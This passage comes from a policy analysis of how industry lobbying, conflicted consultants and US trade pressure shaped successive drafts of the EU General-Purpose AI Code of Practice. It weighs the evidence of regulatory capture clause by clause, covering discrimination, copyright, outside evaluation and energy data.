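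The €35 million covers every EU technology law these companies cared about, so it does not show how much they spent on the code. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had as much reason as anyone to care about the safety and security chapter. The figure is better evidence of the companies' capacity to lobby. A company with a large policy team can attend every meeting, comment on every draft and brief several governments in the same week. A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the large companies had more policy staff than all the civil society organisations combined, and that those organisations "felt drowned out of the process", as Wagner's theory of information capture predicts. The source was giving an impression of staff numbers and had not counted them.

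### The complaint about the consultants

The AI Office also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, to help run the process. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, reported that external consultants would manage the drafting, but the AI Office's call described only logistical and administrative tasks, such as consolidating comments.

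Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors handled communications, dealt with participants and collected questions for meetings. They would also review or summarise written comments that went into the drafting. This last task mattered most because thirteen unpaid experts with other jobs probably could not study every submission from several hundred organisations, so a summary could affect which arguments they noticed.

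All three contractors had links to companies that the code would cover:

| Contractor | Links to model providers |
|---|---|
| Wavestone | Microsoft chose it in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024. It also worked with Google Cloud and was a partner of Amazon's cloud business. |
| Intellera | Accenture, which bought it in April 2024, describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. |
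| CEPS | Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were among its corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can comment on its research priorities. |

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions but cannot overturn their decisions. The complaint focused on the commercial interests of Wavestone and Intellera, Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (4 June 2025). The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests that might harm the performance of the contract, and the groups argued that the Commission should have rejected any consultancy with a commercial stake in the rules. The groups also said that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

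It is less clear whether these interests gave Wavestone reason to favour weaker or stricter rules. Wavestone helps clients adopt Copilot, so it has reason to keep Microsoft happy. But it also advised companies on how to comply with the AI Act, and stricter rules would have brought it more of that work. The investigation gave no example of a summary that misrepresented what a participant had written.

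Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa who has co-authored a report on conflict-of-interest policies for the European Parliament, said the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants, and that ties to companies do "not necessarily and automatically mean they have a conflict of interest". But he thought the ties could compromise the contractors and might be problematic "from a political, democratic or representative point of view", even if they were legal. He thought it was important to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone would not say what it had done for the AI Office, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors did not reply to the investigators.

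The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. Not much follows from this, because most complaints never lead to an inquiry. The office received nearly 3,500 complaints in 2025 and opened 492 inquiries, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

The European Ombudsman had acted on similar complaints before. Agence Europe's *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case* reports the Ombudsman's finding that the Commission had not done enough to rule out legitimate doubts about a contract with the asset manager BlackRock, which it had hired to study how bank supervision could take account of environmental and social factors. In another case, which the European Ombudsman (2023) closed in November of that year, the Commission had hired a competition consultancy to study EU merger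 policy. It ended the contract during the inquiry because people might see the result as biased. Both contractors were to write a study themselves, whereas Wavestone and its partners supported experts who did the writing. The cases are most relevant to the summaries of comments, where Wavestone and its partners came closest to the substance.

### The industrial AI envoy

A year later, the Commission faced a similar dispute over a single adviser. In the spring of 2026, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as the EU's first special envoy for industrial AI. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026), the Commission said on 4 June that Snabe would suspend his participation in several boards, including those of the software company C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ended in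 March 2027. It also announced safeguards for after he leaves the post. A few days later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament were raising concerns about a conflict of interest.

Four campaign groups, including Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and The Good Lobby, also objected. In June they wrote to the Commission about Snabe's role at Siemens and his seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and the investment fund Temasek. The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest* points out that Siemens had lobbied to narrow the AI Act and spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels. The group also cites the EU's staff rules, which forbid officials and special advisers to deal with matters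 in which they have a personal interest that could impair their independence.

The Commission did not answer the letter, and on 10 September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, quoted a campaigner who said that Snabe also owned AI company shares worth millions of euros. According to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026), the Ombudsman asked the Commission to put right its failure to reply. This was not a finding that Snabe had a conflict of interest. The European Ombudsman's case page of 12 November, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), is broader and classifies the issues as the handling of conflicts of interest and a lack of proactive transparency.

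Snabe's appointment came ten months after the Commission had published the code, so it could not have affected the text, but the Commission's handling of the case is relevant. In both disputes, campaigners complained that the Commission had not answered their questions about conflicts of interest. It announced specific safeguards for Snabe, which the public could judge, but had not said publicly whether the consultants had declared their ties or what it had done about them.

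### Later safeguards

The AI Act also provides for an Advisory Forum, which gives the Commission and the AI Board technical advice. Its membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and it has one co-chair from each side. This gives civil society a permanent place that does not depend on workshop invitations. But the forum does not write codes, and it does not prevent the Commission from meeting companies separately or showing them a draft first.

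The same problem could arise with the harmonised standards due to replace the code, because companies can send their own engineers to the committees that write them. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure that the bodies drafting AI standards work more openly.

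## How the code's text changed from draft to draft

The experts who wrote the EU code published three drafts before the final version. The third draft, published in March 2025, weakened several duties that large developers had opposed. The final text made some of these duties firmer again and removed others. On a few points, companies had asked for the exact change that followed, so it is possible to look for capture clause by clause.

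| Disputed point | First two drafts | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list of risks that companies must assess | On an optional list | Not on the mandatory list, but companies must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| Training data from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |
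| Outside evaluation | Assessment by outside experts | The same, but only for risks the company has selected | Evaluation by outside experts, with exceptions |
| Publishing safety information | A duty of "public transparency" | A duty of "public transparency" | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risks |

### The measurable indicators

The drafters originally planned to include key performance indicators, which the final code lacks. Each commitment would have had measures for fulfilling it, and each measure would have had indicators that the AI Office could use to check whether a company had carried it out. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) used the formula that if a model had capability X, mitigations Y would have to be in place, guided by indicators Z. For severe risks, the drafters considered using many indicators,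 so that a company would have to reduce the risk or show convincingly that the harm was extremely unlikely.

Oliver and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept the formula but called the sample indicators preliminary. Their *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators and told participants not to expect any in the final code. Oliver and colleagues wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The change probably made the code harder to enforce, because a company can satisfy a reporting duty by describing what it did, whereas it can clearly miss a measurable target. But there is no sign that companies asked for the change, and the lobby papers that have come to light concern other clauses.

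The number of commitments for the most capable models also fell, from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final code, but this means little because the drafters combined some duties and moved others. For instance, they moved outside evaluation from its own commitment to an appendix.

### The discrimination clause

The list of systemic risks determines which dangers a company must test for and reduce. According to Fortune, the first two drafts both listed large-scale discrimination. The first also listed large-scale disinformation. In the second, the drafters replaced this with large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values, such as through election interference.

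The second draft also introduced a separate list of "additional risks for consideration", which companies could leave aside. In their confidential papers to national governments, Google and Microsoft argued that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged on this optional list. Corporate Europe Observatory found that both companies made this request in identical wording.

The third draft gave them what they wanted by moving discrimination to "other types of risk for potential consideration". A company had to examine it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 objected that companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

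If a model consistently ranked job applications lower when they carried women's names, the second draft would have required its developer to test for this kind of bias on a large scale. Under the third draft, the developer could have argued that much weaker models show the same bias, so the risk was not specific to advanced capabilities, and left the problem to the company that built the hiring software.

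### The arguments for and against the change

The drafters justified the change partly by who was best placed to act. Other companies can build almost anything on a general-purpose model, often without the developer's knowledge. The drafters therefore thought those companies should be responsible for applications that infringe human rights, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in *EU's general purpose AI code*. The drafters also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many developers already used.

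Campaigners and academics disputed both reasons in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter from the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT) to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The other signatories included Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the European Writers' Council. They argued that bias depends on how a developer trains and fine-tunes its model, so companies further down the chain cannot deal with it alone. The AI Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks regardless of anyone else's duties.

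The signatories wrote that all but one of the existing frameworks the drafters had cited failed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in any meaningful way. Google's and Meta's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. If so, the drafters had brought the mandatory list closer to what leading developers were already doing. That can be a sign of influence, although starting from working practice is also a sensible way to write a technical code.

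The legal argument for the change is better. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and discrimination is also a problem in far less capable ones. But the same definition covers negative effects on fundamental rights, and CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds that Recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. CDT argues that the drafters were wrong to require that advanced capabilities cause the risk. The civil society letter adds that the Act also covers models whose impact is equivalent to that of models with high-impact capabilities.

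These passages make it hard to argue that the legislators meant to leave discrimination out. They are not conclusive, because a recital can help to interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

Current and former lawmakers who had negotiated the Act objected in a letter to Virkkunen of 25 March 2025, which Fortune published. They insisted that threats to fundamental rights and democracy count as systemic risks, which the leading developers must test for and reduce. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to reinterpret an agreed law through a code, and warned that if tests for political manipulation were voluntary, a provider that adopted extreme political positions could distort European elections.

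The first signatory was Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act. He thought US pressure might be partly responsible for the change. Negotiators' recollections carry less legal weight than the text they adopted, but their letter is good evidence of what the Parliament's side thought it had agreed.

The drafters took the criticism seriously. Benifei and other negotiators met the AI Office's experts on the day they sent the letter, and he left hopeful that the changes could still be reversed. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who chaired one of the working groups, told Fortune that the letter was strong on the law's scope and that the drafters looked forward to further discussion.

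### Where discrimination ended up

The final code only partly meets these objections. Its mandatory list contains four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Neither discrimination nor child sexual abuse material is on the list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the outcome as a compromise, but finds only a very limited reference to fundamental rights in the four risks, under manipulation.

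However, a company must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, starting from five broad types that include risks to fundamental rights. The developer in the hiring example would have to decide whether its model's bias amounted to a systemic risk and, if so, assess and reduce that risk. The AI Office could then challenge the developer's decision.

The final code is weaker on discrimination than the first two drafts, which required every signatory to assess it, but stronger than the third, which let companies treat it as optional. The claim by Birhane and colleagues that successive drafts made human rights protections optional is therefore accurate for the third draft but overstated for the final code.

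### Does the discrimination clause show capture?

The Carpenter and Moss test covers the public interest, the shift away from it, and the industry's part in causing that shift.

If the AI Act is the measure of the public interest, whether the first requirement is met depends on how one reads the Act's definition of systemic risk. The negotiators' reading seems more natural, since the definition mentions fundamental rights and the recital mentions discrimination. But the drafters' reading was not absurd, and no court has decided between the two.

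The code's text clearly shifted between the second and third drafts. At least two large developers had asked for the change, so it was in their interest. The drafters then reversed part of it, leaving a smaller shift than the one that alarmed the negotiators.

The lobby papers also show deliberate action. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes only fragments and gives no dates, but its account places the request before the third draft. The companies can't have written much earlier, because they asked to move the clause to a list that first appeared in the second draft.

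The claim that the papers caused the change is an inference. Google and Microsoft sent the papers to national governments, which did not write the code. The request could still have reached the drafters, because they met government representatives on the AI Board and both companies could make the same request in the provider workshops or in writing. But the drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft, so two requests may have made little difference.

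The shorter list has other possible causes. During the negotiations, people disagreed over whether "systemic risk" should mean mainly extreme dangers, such as loss of control, or cover fundamental rights equally. Someone who cared most about extreme dangers could have wanted the shorter list without prompting from Google. The political climate had also changed. In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen promised that the code would not create "any extra burden".

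The drafters may not have firmly decided to keep discrimination on the mandatory list before the companies intervened. They had warned in the second draft that they might not yet have reviewed passages they left unchanged.

The companies probably contributed to the change, but the evidence does not show how much. Minutes of the provider workshops or the drafters' own notes might settle this. For now, the clause is a well-documented case of companies getting what they asked for in one draft, but a weaker case of capture in the final code.

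### Copyright checks on third-party data

Copyright drew the most intense lobbying. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter because it concerned how companies collect their data. A source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

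Developers collect some of their training data with their own web crawlers and get the rest from others, often as finished datasets. The first two drafts called for "copyright due diligence" on such datasets, which meant checking them for copyright problems before use. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would force them to prove their compliance and so "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft only required a company to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the data.

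The final code drops even this. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) lists the code's five copyright measures, and the two about acquiring material apply only to web crawling.

The gap matters because some of the most disputed training data came as ready-made collections. Meta used LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books, to train its Llama 3 model. The campaign group Open Future had warned that the third draft would not cover the downloading of pirated books. Copyright law still applies to companies that download them, and the AI Act still requires those companies to have a copyright policy. But an author whose book is in such a collection cannot point to a specific promise in the code that a signatory has broken.

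The final code is stricter about companies' own crawling than the third draft was. The law firm Freshfields found in *The final general purpose AI code of practice* that the drafters had replaced "best efforts" with unqualified commitments throughout the copyright chapter. Signatories must not circumvent technical protections such as paywalls. They must keep their crawlers away from websites recognised as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale, and use technical safeguards to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works. They must also give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain.

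The rule on infringing websites applies only to sites recognised as infringing "at the time of web-crawling". This favours the companies, because they do not break the rule if a site they crawled is recognised as such only later.

The drafters weakened the check on third-party data, which companies had attacked, and then removed it. They never restored any of it, so in one respect it is better evidence of industry influence than the discrimination clause. But the rest of the chapter is evidence against the idea that companies controlled the text. Companies had disliked the copyright measures in general, yet the drafters made several of them firmer in the last round, when companies supposedly had the most bargaining power.

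### Outside evaluation and publication

Every version of the code included outside evaluation, despite the industry's resistance. The first draft had a measure on "independent expert" assessments of risks and mitigations, and the second had a commitment on "external risk assessment". The new wording alone does not show that the duty was weakened.

The change to the risk list had a more serious effect. The signatories of the civil society letter pointed out that outside assessors would look only at the risks a company had itself identified under the third draft. If the company had not selected discrimination, no outside assessor would have to look for it. Companies could also use the change to withhold information about optional risks from businesses that build on their models.

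The final code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or if the company searched early enough and still failed to find qualified evaluators. The second exception could become a loophole, since few organisations can test the most advanced models.

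The duty to publish safety information is looser. A signatory has to publish summaries of its safety framework and of its reports on individual models, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information. The company first judges what is necessary, and a cautious legal department could conclude that very little needs to be published.

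After the code came out, a group of members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had let passages on public transparency be removed at the last minute and provisions on risk assessment and mitigation be weakened. The group included Benifei, Axel Voss and Sergey Lagodinsky, according to *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

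Outsiders cannot easily check this allegation because the drafters published no version between March and July, so any passage they added and then removed in those months never became public. The allegation is consistent with the claim by Nemitz and Oueslati that a few US companies had exclusive access to the latest text, but it does not show that a company asked for the removals.

### Complaints from the industry

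The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, also objected, saying on the day of publication that the final code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". A reader's comment below IPWatchdog's article quotes CCIA's European branch as complaining that the copyright section "has worsened" and now contains measures outside the Act's remit. That complaint matches Freshfields' finding that the wording had become firmer.

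An industry association has reason to call almost any rule disproportionate, particularly just before its members decide whether to sign, so the general complaint is weak evidence. The objection to the copyright section is more credible because an independent comparison of the drafts supports it.

Benifei said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, but that model providers had also "obtained important concessions, so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code". His description seems fair. The companies had won a shorter list of mandatory risks and the removal of checks on third-party data, but had failed to remove outside evaluation or keep the copyright chapter lenient.

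### The exemption for energy data

A smaller dispute was over whether the code excuses companies from something the AI Act plainly requires. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* explains that an annex to the Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. A developer that rents computing power may not have exact figures, but the Act allows an estimate. The code nevertheless makes an exception for companies that lack the data.

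Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, called this a major loophole. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 29 July, in *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*, that Lagodinsky had urged the Commission to fix it when it assessed the code's adequacy. Three days later, the AI Office and the AI Board published their finding that the code was adequate.

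Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, arguing that the exemption violated the law and made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*).

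The Commission argued in its defence that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, and could not amend it to bring it into line with the Act. If so, a code could depart from the law on one point and still pass because the rest was good enough.

In *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (European Ombudsman, 2026), Anjinho asked the Commission to explain this position and respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the code by implementing act, which Lagodinsky had suggested to make the code apply uniformly across the EU. The AI Omnibus removed that option in July 2026, while the inquiry was still open.

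Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October. In the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), she encouraged the Commission to achieve what the Act intends for energy data. This does not oblige the Commission to change the code or companies to produce figures. The Commission has separately had a study carried out on how to measure the energy that AI models use in training and operation, which could eventually make it harder to use missing data as an excuse.

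The energy exemption and the discrimination clause have opposite weaknesses as evidence of capture. The Act's requirement is much clearer for energy, and the exemption spares companies some trouble. But Lagodinsky complained about how the Commission applied the law, and no published lobby paper shows a developer asking for the exemption. The drafters may have added it because they thought some companies really could not get the figures.

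## How the US government pressed the EU on AI rules

In April 2025, while the experts were still drafting the EU code, the US government sent the European Commission and several national governments a letter objecting to it. It had already criticised the AI Act in public. It also threatened the EU with tariffs several times in 2025 and 2026, but mostly over other rules:

- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest online platforms, to treat competitors and business customers fairly.
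- The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content.
- Digital services taxes are levies on the revenue of large technology companies. Individual countries such as France, Italy and Spain impose them, rather than the EU.

Critics in Washington often attack these together with the AI Act, so it is easy to mistake a threat about one for a threat about another.

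| Date | US action | Demand or threat | Rules concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris | Lighter regulation of AI and of US technology companies | AI Act and DSA |
| 21 February 2025 | President Donald Trump's memorandum on foreign taxes and fines | Tariffs in answer to unfair burdens on US companies | Digital taxes, fines, digital regulation and content moderation, without naming AI |
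| April 2025 | The US Mission's letter | A pause in the AI Act, or at least changes to the code | AI Act and EU code |
| July and August 2025 | Trade deal and joint statement | An end to "unjustified digital trade barriers" | Network fees and customs duties on electronic transmissions |
| June 2026 | Trump's threat of a 100% tariff | No new digital services taxes | National digital taxes |
| 24 July 2026 | Trump's announcement of a Section 301 investigation | Reversal of fines on US companies, and a tariff | Mainly the DMA |

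### How the companies' complaints reached Washington

Meta said early on that it would take its complaints to the US government. In February 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said at an event in Brussels that the code was "unworkable and infeasible" and that Meta would not sign it as it stood. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli report in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* that Kaplan said the new administration was prepared to defend American technology companies, and added: "Obviously we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience."

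The administration needed little persuading to press the EU on its AI rules. Vice President Vance told the AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and criticised both the AI Act and the DSA (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). CBS News also quoted him warning foreign governments that were thinking of "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the summit's joint statement. The speech made the administration's general position clear but contained no specific request about the code.

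Ten days later, Trump's memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025) directed the US Trade Representative, who is responsible for trade negotiations, to set up a process for American businesses to report foreign taxes and regulations that harmed them disproportionately.

The trade associations wrote to Trump on 12 March. There were fourteen of them, including the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the technology association CCIA. Their letter, NFTC's *Multi-association letter to President Trump on international AI priorities* (2025), was about what the administration should put in its forthcoming AI Action Plan. They asked it to:

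- use "available diplomatic and economic tools" to deter foreign governments from adopting harmful AI rules;
- include AI in the negotiations for any new trade agreement;
- oppose rules that force companies to hand over source code or model weights, or to store data locally;
- promote a US-led framework for AI standards in bodies such as the G7, the OECD and the United Nations;
- continue joint research and voluntary evaluations of advanced models with American companies, so that foreign regulators would accept those models.

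The last request shows that the associations accepted some safety testing. They wanted tests that companies had agreed with their own government, and they wanted other countries to recognise the results.

Only one sentence of the letter is about the EU. In it, the associations called the EU's AI rules "highly prescriptive and overarching" and warned that other countries might use them as a template. They also mentioned Brazil's plans for AI regulation and accused China of using subsidies and economic influence to spread an approach hostile to US interests. They did not mention the code. But Agence Europe covered the letter within two weeks, so readers in Brussels could learn what the associations wanted from the administration (Stieffatre, *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*).

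### What the US Mission asked for

The US Mission to the EU sent its own letter the following month. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) first reported the letter on 25 April in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. The Commission confirmed receiving it, but neither side published it.

Press reports differ on the main US demand. The most detailed, Bertuzzi's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (2025), is based on a commentary that the news service MLex had seen. It reports that the US government made a démarche, a formal diplomatic request, for the Commission to pause implementation of the AI Act or at least fix the flaws in the code. PYMNTS also reported a request for a pause, lasting until the Commission had dealt with the American objections. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*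 reported instead that the Mission wanted the code withdrawn. Bertuzzi's version seems more reliable, since a government that wanted the code withdrawn would have had little reason to propose amendments.

The Mission proposed five:

1. more flexibility for companies;
2. less prescriptive measures;
3. closer alignment with the AI Act;
4. stronger protection of trade secrets;
5. a clearer explanation of how the code relates to EU copyright law.

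The Mission was commenting on the third draft, which had already moved closer to the companies' positions on several points. The Mission still considered the code "excessively burdensome", according to a person who spoke to Volpicelli and colleagues, and offered to have US government experts explain its objections to EU officials.

*EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, 2025) quotes the Mission's complaint that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act". This is true but does not prove much, because the Act left the detail to a code, and any useful code has to contain things the Act does not. It matters more whether a measure explains an existing duty or creates a new one, which has to be settled measure by measure.

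The Mission also wrote to national governments, as Google and Microsoft had done. This gave the United States a second way to exert influence, through the AI Board.

### Whether industry was behind the letter

Haeck found that the Mission echoed many concerns of US technology executives and lobbyists. Meta and Google had repeatedly complained that the code went beyond the Act, and a Google executive had objected to its measures on copyright and outside testing. This overlap, Kaplan's remark and the associations' letter together make it likely that companies influenced what the Mission wrote.

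Vance had attacked European AI regulation in a speech a month before the associations wrote to Trump, so their letter does not show that they caused the US government to intervene. The US Chamber of Commerce followed the administration's lead in welcoming the speech. Richards (2025), a policy director at the Chamber, praised Vance on 3 March for moving the debate away from treating AI as inherently a safety problem. The administration and the companies already agreed on the general direction of AI policy.

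The companies' influence is easier to see in details, such as how a code should protect trade secrets, than in a vice president's general dislike of European regulation. The Mission may have taken its five requests from companies' submissions to the drafters, or its own experts may have reached similar conclusions by reading the draft. Correspondence between the Mission and the companies before the letter could show which happened.

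Carpenter and Moss count a policy shift as regulatory capture only if the industry itself brings it about. A foreign government weakening a rule for its own strategic reasons does not meet that definition, even if companies benefit. If companies supplied the arguments and asked the government to deliver them, the letter counts as indirect industry action.

The associations continued to make their case in Washington, where the Chamber's head of international regulatory affairs testified at a House subcommittee hearing on the AI Act on 21 May (Heather, 2025, *Written Testimony of Sean Heather*).

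### The tariff memorandum and the trade deal

Trump's memorandum of February 2025 was the first of these measures to threaten tariffs. He promised tariffs and other responses whenever a foreign government imposed a fine, tax or other burden on US companies that was "discriminatory, disproportionate", or designed to transfer money or intellectual property away from them. He told the Trade Representative to decide whether to renew investigations into the digital services taxes of six countries, four of them in the EU. He also told other officials to examine whether European rules pushed American companies to moderate content in ways that undermined free speech, a common US complaint about the DSA.

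Although the memorandum does not mention AI, the administration could have used it against the AI Act because it also covers regulations that might "inhibit the growth or intended operation" of US companies. Developers and EU officials therefore had reason to think that a dispute over AI rules could end in tariffs, even though Trump had not threatened any.

The US and the EU announced a trade deal in late July 2025. The EU agreed to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods, and the US set a 15% tariff on most European goods (Thompson Hine, *Details Emerge on the U.S.-EU Trade Deal Announced in July*, 2025). A joint statement on 21 August, which the German Marshall Fund (2025) says is not legally binding, gave more details.

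The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) sets out the digital terms in one short paragraph. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make companies such as Netflix or Google pay telecoms operators for the traffic they generate. Neither side would charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and both would seek a permanent global ban on such duties. Trump had complained about network fees and called for a permanent ban on the duties in his February memorandum, so the United States obtained at least two things it had asked for.

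The United States did not obtain a promise on the AI Act, the DMA or the DSA. The statement names none of them, although it names several other EU laws that the United States disliked. The EU agreed to address American concerns about its deforestation regulation, provide more flexibility under its carbon import tax and propose changes to its rules on companies' supply chains. EU negotiators were willing to discuss individual laws, so the digital ones were probably left out on purpose.

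But the US government could call the DMA an "unjustified" barrier, and the Commission could reply that it was justified and that the promise did not apply. The US Commerce Secretary did not rule out further talks on what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies", according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

The statement does mention AI as a product for sale. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres and planned to adopt US-style security requirements to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". This falls well short of the trade associations' request to include AI objectives in trade negotiations, because it doesn't change European rules on AI models.

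### The Section 301 threat

The dispute over digital rules escalated in June 2026, when Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). The Commission did not change its position, according to China Daily's *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats* (2026).

In July, a group of US lawmakers asked Trump to investigate the DMA and the DSA under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices judged unfair to US commerce (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). On 23 July, two days after that report, the Commission fined Google €890 million after finding that it had broken the DMA through its ranking of search results and its limits on how app developers could direct customers to offers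 outside its app store (Campbell, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*).

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said on the day of the Google fine that it created uncertainty for the trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). On 24 July, Trump reacted to the fine with a post that announced a formal investigation into fines on American companies and listed earlier penalties on Apple, Meta and Amazon. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and insisted that the penalties "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). None of these penalties was imposed under the AI Act, and the Commission could not yet fine model providers.

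Section 301 had become more important because the Supreme Court struck down Trump's biggest tariffs, which had a different legal basis. The day before the announcement, the White House used Section 301 to impose double-digit tariffs on more than 60 countries that it accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour. An anti-dumping specialist quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai thought the US government was turning Section 301 from a tool for trade disputes into a general economic weapon (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*).

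It is unclear whether the digital investigation ever formally began. Trump said the post served as notice of an immediate investigation, but when the Trade Representative opens a case on his own initiative, the law requires him to publish the decision in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Until he does, the announcement is better understood as a threat than a pending case.

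Later US trade measures had other grounds:

- In August 2026 the US government renewed its pressure over the EU's environmental and human rights rules for supply chains, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).
- In October the Trade Representative's office was examining whether the EU's carbon import tax harmed American producers (Law360, *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*).
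- In November it proposed tariffs after investigating 14 economies for excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

The November tariffs are therefore not a response to the AI Act or the code. But the Google case suggests how the US government might react if the Commission fined an American model provider. In April 2025, a White House spokesperson had already called fines totalling €700 million on Apple and Meta "economic extortion".

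### The arguments on each side

US officials and trade associations make three main arguments. The first is that European rules burden American companies with costs that have little to do with risk. In their letter, the associations complained of overlapping requirements that "over-regulate" harmless uses of AI. The objection is reasonable for some parts of the AI Act, but less so for the code's safety and security chapter, which covers only a small number of highly capable models.

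They also argue that the rules discriminate against American companies. Greer pointed out that the EU's fines on Google alone exceeded 2% of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute. Five of the six gatekeepers that Superville and Binkley list are American, and the other, ByteDance, is Chinese. The Commission has consistently rejected the charge. It could reply that the DMA covers companies based on their size, and that most of the largest happen to be American.

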